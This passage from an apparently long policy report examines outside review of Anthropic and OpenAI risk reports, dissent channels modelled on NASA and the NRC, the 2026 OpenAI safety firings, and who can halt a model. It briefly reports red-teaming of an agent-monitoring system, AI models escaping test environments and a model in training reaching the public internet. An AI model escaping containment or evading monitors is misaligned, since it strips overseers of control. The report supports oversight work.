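OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a rule for rotating assessors. OpenAI's pilots are short enough that assessors don't get used to what they see. But six weeks is probably too short to learn how a large company works, since audit firms seem to need years. Transluce intends to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but it has not settled the details with OpenAI. METR has the opposite problem at Anthropic, where it has reviewed at least four risk reports since October 2025 and now has desks in the building. A staggered rotation would be easy to arrange and would preserve what METR has learned.

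### When Anthropic must invite a review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that the public version omits that much.

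Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but the announcement was not based on its current models, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable and makes a review compulsory. Either way, the Trust has had the power since April 2026 to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, though the result may stay private.

Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, and neither they nor their organization may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the review and their superiors may not be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic employees. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reason to be candid. For example, their success should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, this would allow an organization that earns 90% of its income from AI developers. The Trust must also approve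 the choice of reviewers, which is a better protection than this wording.

The timing weakens the review. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it and decided whether to proceed. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but doesn't yet require this. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

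About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check could catch an evaluation that finished three days late, but it would not examine whether doubling the interval afterwards was wise, because it covers only procedure. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to publish the results.

### What the reviewers found

In the clearest success, one METR employee spent three weeks in 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's staff had worked with the system for longer and had apparently missed them. The employee's special skill may explain this as well as their being an outsider does.

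METR's original review of the February 2026 Risk Report was blunter than its revised one. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR thought that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had ignored the danger of research speeding up long before AI could do all of it. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but that it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests. According to the updated review, METR reached this view after reading five passages missing from the public version and receiving answers to more than two dozen questions. The review may have improved Anthropic's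 published argument, but it did not change any decision about a model.

The August report shows what a reader of the private version can add. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. It thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two, though it considered the estimate more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the versions. METR, which calculated 1.97 from the private figures, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but it made it sound settled that the figure was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models in question was low.

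METR's largest investigation ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on tasks with clear goals (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), which also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

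Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it could redact any nonpublic information, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. METR's next report should show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

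An earlier exercise with four developers, which concerned misbehaving AI agents, went more smoothly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that, with a few stated exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the speed of a company's research is a more valuable secret, so developers may be least open about the measure that Anthropic's highest threshold depends on.

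Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met that threshold. METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic had its own legal reasons to be careful in the filing.

### Auditors who need permission

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a more systematic arrangement, in which outside auditors would use deep but secure access to nonpublic information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. They would examine the whole company as well as its models. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit at level one to continuous checking at level four that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. It recommends level one for frontier developers in general and level two as an early goal for the most advanced.

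The lower levels may be more useful against normalization of deviance than they sound, because people who have drifted are usually sincere and will hand over what an auditor requests. But the auditor has to know what to request. Anthropic could not have told an auditor about its 50,000 unfiltered contractors in 2025, because it didn't know about them itself. An auditor who could search the company's systems might have found them, but one who relied on documents and interviews almost certainly would not have.

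The main objection to outside reviewers is that they see only what the developer lets them see. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and present only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would have to step aside. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, a power that banks don't have over their examiners.

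METR's published work counts against part of this. It exposed the miscounted survey answer, the 1.97 figure and the extent of the redactions, which an evaluator anxious to please would have left out. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall judgment of the risk in both the February and August reviews, as one would expect if the risk was low or if METR was too deferential. Only a case in which METR thinks a model is too dangerous to use would show which explanation is right, and METR would then need someone with the power to stop the model.

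Outside reviewers can find independent funding more easily than independent experts. The people who best understand frontier models have mostly worked at the companies that build them or have friends there, and the FAA's experience shows the risk of a regulator leaving too much to the experts it oversees. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests make a review team's ties to the developer less of a concern because a second team can check the results.

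The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to reduce auditors' remaining dependence on developers. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could randomly assign auditors from an approved list, set their fees and have a second team recheck some of the results. A legal right of access would prevent developers from turning auditors away. Random assignment would make little difference at first because only a handful of organizations are qualified, but the fund could also pay to train more auditors.

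## Can a formal dissent channel change a launch decision?

Outside reviewers get much of their information from staff, who are often the first to see a danger. The night before Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against the launch, but their objection never reached the officials who made the final decision.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, 1986, the engineers heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. They had a few hours to prepare charts for a teleconference that evening, which 34 people joined from Thiokol, the Marshall center and the launch site. The Presidential Commission and Vaughan both later reconstructed the call.

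Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings had warmed to at least 53°F, the lowest temperature the Shuttle had flown at. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy complained that Thiokol was making up a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether it expected him to wait until April.

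The engineers' case had a weakness. Their charts showed hot gas getting past a ring at 53°F but also at 75°F, so Marshall could reply that temperature made little difference. The full flight record would have been much more persuasive, because it showed damage on every cold flight and few of the warm ones, but nobody had charted it. When Marshall pressed Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's leading expert on the seals, to quantify his worry, he could say only that a colder launch was a move "away from goodness".

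Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers agreed to recommend a launch without polling the engineers. One of them, Joseph Kilminster, told Marshall that the evidence was inconclusive and faxed a signed recommendation. When Marshall asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

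Boisjoly later testified that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal review. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the call ended. By his account, Marshall's managers told him the matter was not his concern. The managers did not tell the officials above them about the dispute, because they considered it settled at their own level and the cold violated no written launch criterion. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

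### Objecting to a decision that breaks no rule

If Boisjoly had called a compliance hotline that night, he would have had almost nothing to report, because hotlines are for reporting broken rules. The contractor had given its advice, a vice president had signed it and the customer had accepted it. A dissent channel lets people contest a decision even if it follows every rule. Somebody must record the objection, answer it and, if the two sides still disagree, pass it to someone more senior. An organization that has drifted mostly obeys its own rules, so a hotline will miss many of the important problems.

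Dissent channels that look alike on paper can differ in whether they can change a decision. *Stifling Dissent*, a survey of US government agencies by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of an objection from those that investigate it and reach a conclusion. Channels that investigate exist mostly at agencies where the disputes are technical. POGO found few public cases in which any channel had led to a change.

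### How NASA handles a dissent

NASA had the same trouble in 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, an engineer named Rodney Rocha wanted pictures of the wing where foam had struck it. Managers declined to get them. Rocha wrote an email calling their decision wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but never sent it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

NASA now has a formal procedure for appealing to higher management. Its governance policy gives anyone facing a decision three choices: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and file a Formal Dissent (NASA, 2023). The dissenter must ask for the objection to be recorded. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on, along with their positions, reasons and recommendations, and jointly present them to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal level by level, up to the NASA Administrator.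 Any manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to both the dissenter and the managers above.

Joint presentation addresses the problem in 1986, when Mulloy and his colleagues alone decided whether to pass the dispute on. An earlier version of the process, described in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, also notified the management level above the one that would hear the case.

The dissenter gets help from a technical authority, a senior engineer or safety specialist whose funding and reporting line are separate from the project's. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a set of training slides from NASA's Goddard center, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) say that technical authorities should look for people who may disagree, try to settle the matter early and then guide the dissenter through the process. Anyone may file a dissent, whatever their seniority, and NASA prohibits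 retribution.

The procedure has two weaknesses. None of its steps has a deadline, although the head of a NASA center can ask for a faster hearing. NASA also expects the dissenter to bring a well-supported argument based on data, which Boisjoly lacked. The procedure would have brought his objection to top officials, but they could still have asked him for proof. The requirement to agree on the facts first might have helped him more, since somebody would probably have had to list every flight with its temperature.

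Public data on how often NASA staff file a Formal Dissent is hard to find, but two Shuttle launches show what open objection can do. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against flying Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the foam on its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to their objections and decided to fly. They recorded their objections on the launch paperwork but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the Shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that is weak evidence about who was right.

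In February 2009 the objectors prevailed. A valve in the hydrogen system had broken on an earlier flight, and after an all-day review managers postponed the next launch because engineers could not yet show that another break would be harmless. The Shuttle flew in March after more tests. Neither case shows that the channel works for a junior engineer, because in both the objectors spoke in the launch review itself, and in 2006 they were among the most senior people in the room.

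### The nuclear regulator's two programs

The NRC has separate dissent procedures for decisions it is about to make and decisions it has already made. The first, non-concurrence, allows an employee who helps write or review a draft to formally refuse to agree with it, according to the NRC. This triggers a written response, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* explains, and an employee who is not satisfied with it can then file a differing professional opinion.

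A differing professional opinion contests an established position. Under the NRC's directive (2023), any employee or eligible contractor may file one on a technical, legal or policy matter. A panel of staff who know the subject reviews it, and the dissenter has a say in setting up the panel. A senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, then issues a decision with reasons. The agency aims to finish within 135 business days, a little over six months. Appeals go to the NRC's top staff official or to the commissioners, and the agency aims to resolve them within another 77 business days. Managers can act at once if the objection concerns an immediate danger.

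Few people use the program. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, of which 24 had led to a decision and one had been withdrawn. In a staff survey, 15% said they would be unwilling to file one.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion through the program in July 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The NRC rejected the opinion and, in September 2014, his appeal. It gave him a reasoned answer at each stage, but the process took 14 months, and the reactors kept running. That pace may suit a dispute over a plant that will operate for decades, but it would be too slow to affect a launch the next morning.

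Delay is an old complaint. In 2000 the NRC's inspector general reported in *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* that some cases had stayed open for years and that staff strongly believed filing would harm their careers. Harrison's internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), collected more than 400 concerns about the two programs, and agency records confirmed those about delay. The 2023 directive added a rapid route for simpler cases. In *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance asks for still faster handling and for ways to settle disputes without escalation. These changes could save a lot of time, but they could also be used to politely talk people out of objecting.

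The most worrying evidence concerns retaliation. An NRC study surveyed people who had used the programs, and Utility Dive reports that everyone who responded in 2016 felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The number of respondents must have been small, since the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* estimates fewer than a dozen filings a year. The survey was also voluntary, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The survey can't establish a rate of retaliation, but its results would probably discourage a colleague who was deciding whether to file.

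The staff and managers Harrison interviewed also largely agreed that the NRC would keep both programs even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a respectable reason to have a channel, but an organization that wants one as protection against drift also has to check whether good objections ever change decisions.

### Why people stay silent

A dissent channel can change a launch decision only if someone uses it. For *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote asked 1,751 airline crew members about situations in which they had thought they should speak up. The crew members had stayed silent in about half of them. If five people notice a fault and each independently has a 50% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is 97% (1 − 0.5^5). But people take cues from one another, so their decisions to speak are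 not independent. On the Challenger call, several engineers still opposed the launch, yet nobody answered the final invitation to disagree.

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees in various industries, and 85% recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. They often feared being seen as troublemakers or thought that speaking up would make no difference. A dissent channel can help with the belief that speaking up is useless by guaranteeing an answer, but the fear of being seen as a troublemaker is much harder to address.

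Even the power to halt work may go unused. Many oil, gas and construction companies give every worker stop-work authority, the right to stop a job that looks unsafe. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in April 2010, when they explained away a failed pressure test. Nobody stopped the job, and the blowout killed 11 people. A study of stop-work authority by David Weber and colleagues (2018) takes its title from a common complaint, *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done"*. Stop-work authority helps workers who already believe a job is dangerous and will accept the consequences of saying so, but it does little for a crew that has persuaded itself that all is well.

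Some organizations try to overcome silence by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), compared sincere dissenters with three versions of this role. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the appointed advocates. In a related experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

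These were short exercises with students, but a study of working adults had a similar result. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) describes an experiment in which 201 employees and managers made a business decision in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and genuine disagreement among members reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did. An appointed critic is probably still better than none, but is a poor substitute for hearing from employees who actually disagree.

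### What AI developers offer

Anthropic's noncompliance policy of February 2026 is among the most detailed that an AI developer has published. A worker who suspects a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy can raise it informally or file a formal report, which can be anonymous. Formal reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default, though other recipients are available, and the board receives quarterly updates. The policy also prohibits retaliation. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that outside research partners also seem able to use the channel. It adds that the policy isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under rules it has not published.

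The alternative recipients matter a great deal because the Responsible Scaling Officer also helps decide whether a model goes ahead. The larger limit is that the noncompliance policy covers only breaches. An Anthropic engineer who believed that a planned release complied with the Responsible Scaling Policy but was still a mistake would be in Boisjoly's position. The engineer could argue with colleagues, and Anthropic may well encourage that, but the noncompliance policy gives the engineer no right to an answer.

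OpenAI publishes its general policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. Under its Preparedness Framework, any employee can use that policy to report possible violations of the framework or concerns about how the company is carrying it out. An employee could therefore report that a test was too weak, even if no rule had been broken. OpenAI promises to investigate reports of noncompliance but does not promise to answer disagreements. Google's code of conduct, which covers Google DeepMind's staff, invites reports and forbids retaliation. Google does not appear to have published a separate channel for objections to a model's release.

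California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve a violation, so the law protects some dissent about decisions that follow the rules. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, and send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors and officers.

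| Channel | What someone can contest | Who responds | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Formal Dissent | Any decision the dissenter thinks is against NASA's interest | The next level of management, up to the Administrator | No fixed deadline |
| NRC non-concurrence | A draft the employee helped to write or review | The managers responsible for it | Before the document is final |
| NRC differing professional opinion | An established position | A senior manager, after a panel's review | Goal of 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal |
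| Anthropic's noncompliance policy | A suspected breach of its scaling policy | By default, the Responsible Scaling Officer | Updates to the board every quarter |
| SB 53's internal channel | A breach of the law or a catastrophic danger | The developer | Monthly updates to the person who reported |

Under SB 53, a monthly update can consist of "we are still looking into it", and the developer can release the model in the meantime. The law protects only staff with safety duties, so an engineer on a product team may not be covered. It protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but has no provision for conversations with outside safety researchers, which became important in the autumn of 2026.

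### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined it from outside. Wang was a program manager, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

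The two sides disagree about why. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), the three reply that Wang had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported her accidental click within minutes. They deny leaking to the press or acting outside their jobs.

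OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's further claims that each of the three fired employees had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR states, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It also expresses strong agreement with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping outside assessors and setting clear rules for working with them.

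Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and a company may fire someone for mishandling secrets even if that person also raises safety concerns. None of the three accounts describes someone who filed a formal objection to a launch and lost their job for it. But the firings damage a dissent channel whoever is right. Korbak and coauthors write that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and if the rules were as unclear as they say, a cautious employee would now avoid any conversation that might be forbidden. OpenAI would have limited the damage by giving specific written reasons, at least to the people it fired.

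Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on October 29 with 11 sets of questions, to be answered by November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. It had answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31, and the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called that answer insufficient.

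In the October letter, the lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply did not mention these warnings. If the account is accurate, the employees raised the right problem with the right people, but the executives put the shipping schedule first and decided the matter in a conversation.

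### Leaving instead

An employee whose objection is overruled can resign. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that an organization can become less able to correct itself when leaving is easy, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave.

Several people left AI developers over such disputes in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February, warning of risks. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware work, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the US military. PC Gamer's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns over concerns about surveillance of Americans* (2026) quotes her objections to surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization, and suggests that she was also troubled by how little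 the company had deliberated. Sam Altman had said of the agreement that the technology was not ready for many uses and that the company would work through them slowly, with technical safeguards.

In September a researcher left Anthropic, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026). Amodei conceded part of the point that month when he called for slower development. Detailed public responses to the two resignations from Anthropic are hard to find.

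These people objected to decisions or to a company's whole direction, so a hotline for reporting breaches would have been little use to them. The public can learn from a resignation that something may be wrong, but not whether the company had considered the objection and had a good answer. Some of the departures may reflect disagreements about values that no internal procedure could resolve.

### An answer before the launch

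No frontier developer appears to have published a rule that lets staff enter an objection in a launch review and requires a written answer before the release. OpenAI comes closest. Its Preparedness Framework provides for a record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary of test results and of the group's recommendation. Staff can therefore learn why the group reached its view, but the framework does not require anyone to answer their objections. Anthropic's staff can object when a public Risk Report leaves out too much, but that objection is about the report rather than the release. Developers may do more in private.

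The reported warnings at OpenAI show that employees can argue constantly without leaving a record. Suppose the two employees had filed a half-page objection stating which tests ran without proper monitoring and what a model might do unobserved. An executive would have had to write and sign an answer beneath it. "The tests have to move fast" looks much worse in a signed answer than it sounds in a meeting, so the executive might have paid for the monitoring instead. If not, the objection and the answer would both have gone to the next level, and investigators could have read them after the breach.

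The time limits would have to suit a developer's schedule. The NRC's six months is far too slow, and NASA's lack of any deadline relies too much on goodwill. A developer could require an answer within three working days or before the release, whichever comes first, and automatically escalate any unanswered objection. It should accept objections like Boisjoly's, in which an expert can explain why a condition is outside all previous experience but can't quantify the danger. Whoever replies would then have to cite the evidence that covers that condition.

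Such a procedure could attract trivial objections, or people who use it to delay projects they dislike. Hyde and colleagues warn NASA staff against holding up decisions by threatening to file. But the NRC receives only about three differing professional opinions a year, so too few objections seems the more likely problem. The number filed is also a poor measure because, as Harrison points out, it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. A developer would learn more from the share of objections it answered before the launch, how often an answer changed the plan, and whether the people who objected were still working there and getting promoted two years later.

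## Who can stop a model, and who must prove what before work resumes?

An objection can stop a launch only if it reaches someone with the power to stop it, and even then the outcome often depends on how much proof that person demands. The night before Challenger's last flight, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and they couldn't. If the rule had been to launch only with proof that it was safe, the Shuttle would have stayed on the ground, because nobody could have proved that either.

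### Two rules for the same evidence

Reviewers can let work proceed unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or hold it until someone shows that it is safe. American law requires a drug company to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For dietary supplements, a 1994 law instead requires the agency to show that a product is unsafe before forcing it off the market. The agency proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant sold for weight loss, in 1997, but did not ban it until 2004.

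The two rules agree when the evidence for safety or danger is strong, and differ when it is thin, as it usually is for a new system. Suppose a developer will accept a model that breaks its restrictions in no more than 1% of difficult tasks, and reviewers want 95% confidence before they call it either safe or dangerous. (The numbers are invented.)

| Test result | Proceed unless danger is shown | Hold unless safety is shown |
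|---|---|---|
| 200 tests, 0 to 5 failures | Proceed | Hold |
| 200 tests, 6 or more failures | Stop | Hold |
| 1,000 tests, 0 to 4 failures | Proceed | Proceed |
| 1,000 tests, 5 to 15 failures | Proceed | Hold |
| 1,000 tests, 16 or more failures | Stop | Hold |

Even a perfect record on 200 tests doesn't show that the model is safe, because a model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 200 about 13% of the time (0.99^200). Yet the first rule lets the model through with as many as five failures in those 200 tests. A team that wants to launch therefore has a reason to run few tests under the first rule, since a small test can't provide much evidence of danger, and a reason to run more under the second.

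The second rule also holds back models that are safe enough. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would fail to qualify in 56% of 1,000-test trials. The opposite mistake is about as common under the first rule, which would let through a model with a 1.5% failure rate in 57% of trials. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm a failure would do. A few weeks' delay is reasonable if it prevents irreversible harm, but harder to justify if it only prevents some rude answers.

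### An engineering authority outside the project

After the loss of Columbia in 2003, the accident investigators recommended that NASA take safety requirements away from the people who ran the Shuttle's schedule. They proposed an independent technical authority, staffed by engineers who were paid directly by headquarters and had no responsibility for cost or deadlines. It would control the technical requirements and have the sole power to grant waivers, so Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint under such a system. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that each Shuttle was ready to fly.

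One of the investigators' models was SUBSAFE, a program the US Navy set up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Under SUBSAFE, a manager building a submarine can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has approved. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarines improved in other ways too, but few safety reforms have such a good record.

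NASA had its own independent technical authority in place by early 2005. The chief engineer held the authority and gave personal warrants to engineers, each responsible for the requirements of a particular system or discipline. That year, Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT simulated how the arrangement might fare over time in *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority*. In about three-quarters of 200 runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, its influence rose at first and then collapsed. Even in the good runs it slowly weakened, because years of success made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere. The results depend on the modelers' assumptions, but they show a plausible way for a safeguard against normalization of deviance to weaken over time.

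NASA changed this design in 2007, when new rules dropped the personal warrants and passed the authority down through the directors of its centers to engineers, safety specialists and medical staff. These people are still funded separately from the projects they check. But a project's manager now formally accepts the remaining risk, provided the technical authorities agree that it is acceptable. Whoever owns a requirement has the power to waive it. The new arrangement relies more on engineers close to the hardware, and it also relies on center directors, who want their centers to win and keep projects.

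NASA did not maintain this separation everywhere. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials in NASA's program for a new Moon rocket and capsule held both technical authority and program responsibilities. It warned that cost and schedule pressure could impair their independence, and noted that the Columbia investigators had criticized the same conflict.

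Even a fully independent engineer may not have the final say. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety recommended against flying Discovery, and the Administrator overruled them.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so directors can read the criticism, but only after the decision has been made.

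Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models would pose risks anyway. The report must then explain how this comparison affected the decision. If the comparison plays "a major role", the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is a useful check because every developer could make the same argument at once. However, the policy has no test for what counts as major, so the people who want to proceed can influence whether they need the extra approvals.

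The Responsible Scaling Officer is the nearest equivalent to NASA's technical authority. The officer's duties include approving models, interpreting the policy, reviewing major contracts and making sure safety work has enough resources. But the policy doesn't guarantee the officer a separate budget or a reporting line outside management, and it doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

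Anthropic's policy also doesn't consistently put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. If Anthropic has a clear lead, the policy requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may also require one if all of Anthropic's competitors can make such an argument. In other cases, the company has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Companies should weigh benefits, but they usually have better evidence about those than about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and they receive some of the benefits themselves.

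In August 2026 Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That may have been true of the safeguards it had then. But Anthropic had also reported models escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. A reviewer using the second rule would therefore have asked for evidence that the safeguards worked.

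### Advice, decision and oversight at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then judges how much risk remains. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the framework, leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, can accept or reject that advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

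The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release, under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The committee's chair sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but not on the board of the company that earns the revenue. On paper, this is closer to an independent power to stop a model than anything in Anthropic's policy. But the committee can use this power only if it learns about a problem in time, and it depends heavily on management for information, although embedded assessors now give it a second source.

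Outsiders know less about who does the daily work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

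Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now have responsibility for particular risks. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. TNW worried that no single team could now see all the risks together, but also gave the case for the change, that a central team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten. NASA's experience suggests asking who controls these specialists' budgets and promotions, and whether the specialists can refuse approval. If Jain has that control and can refuse approval, the change may do little harm. If the heads of the teams that build the models control the budgets and promotions, the specialists are in much the same position as Boeing's in-house representatives.

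### How OpenAI stopped and restarted

In 2026, OpenAI stopped different parts of its work after the Hugging Face breach in July, after early tests of Astra's hacking ability, and after a model in training reached the public internet in September.

| What stopped | Why | Condition for resuming | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
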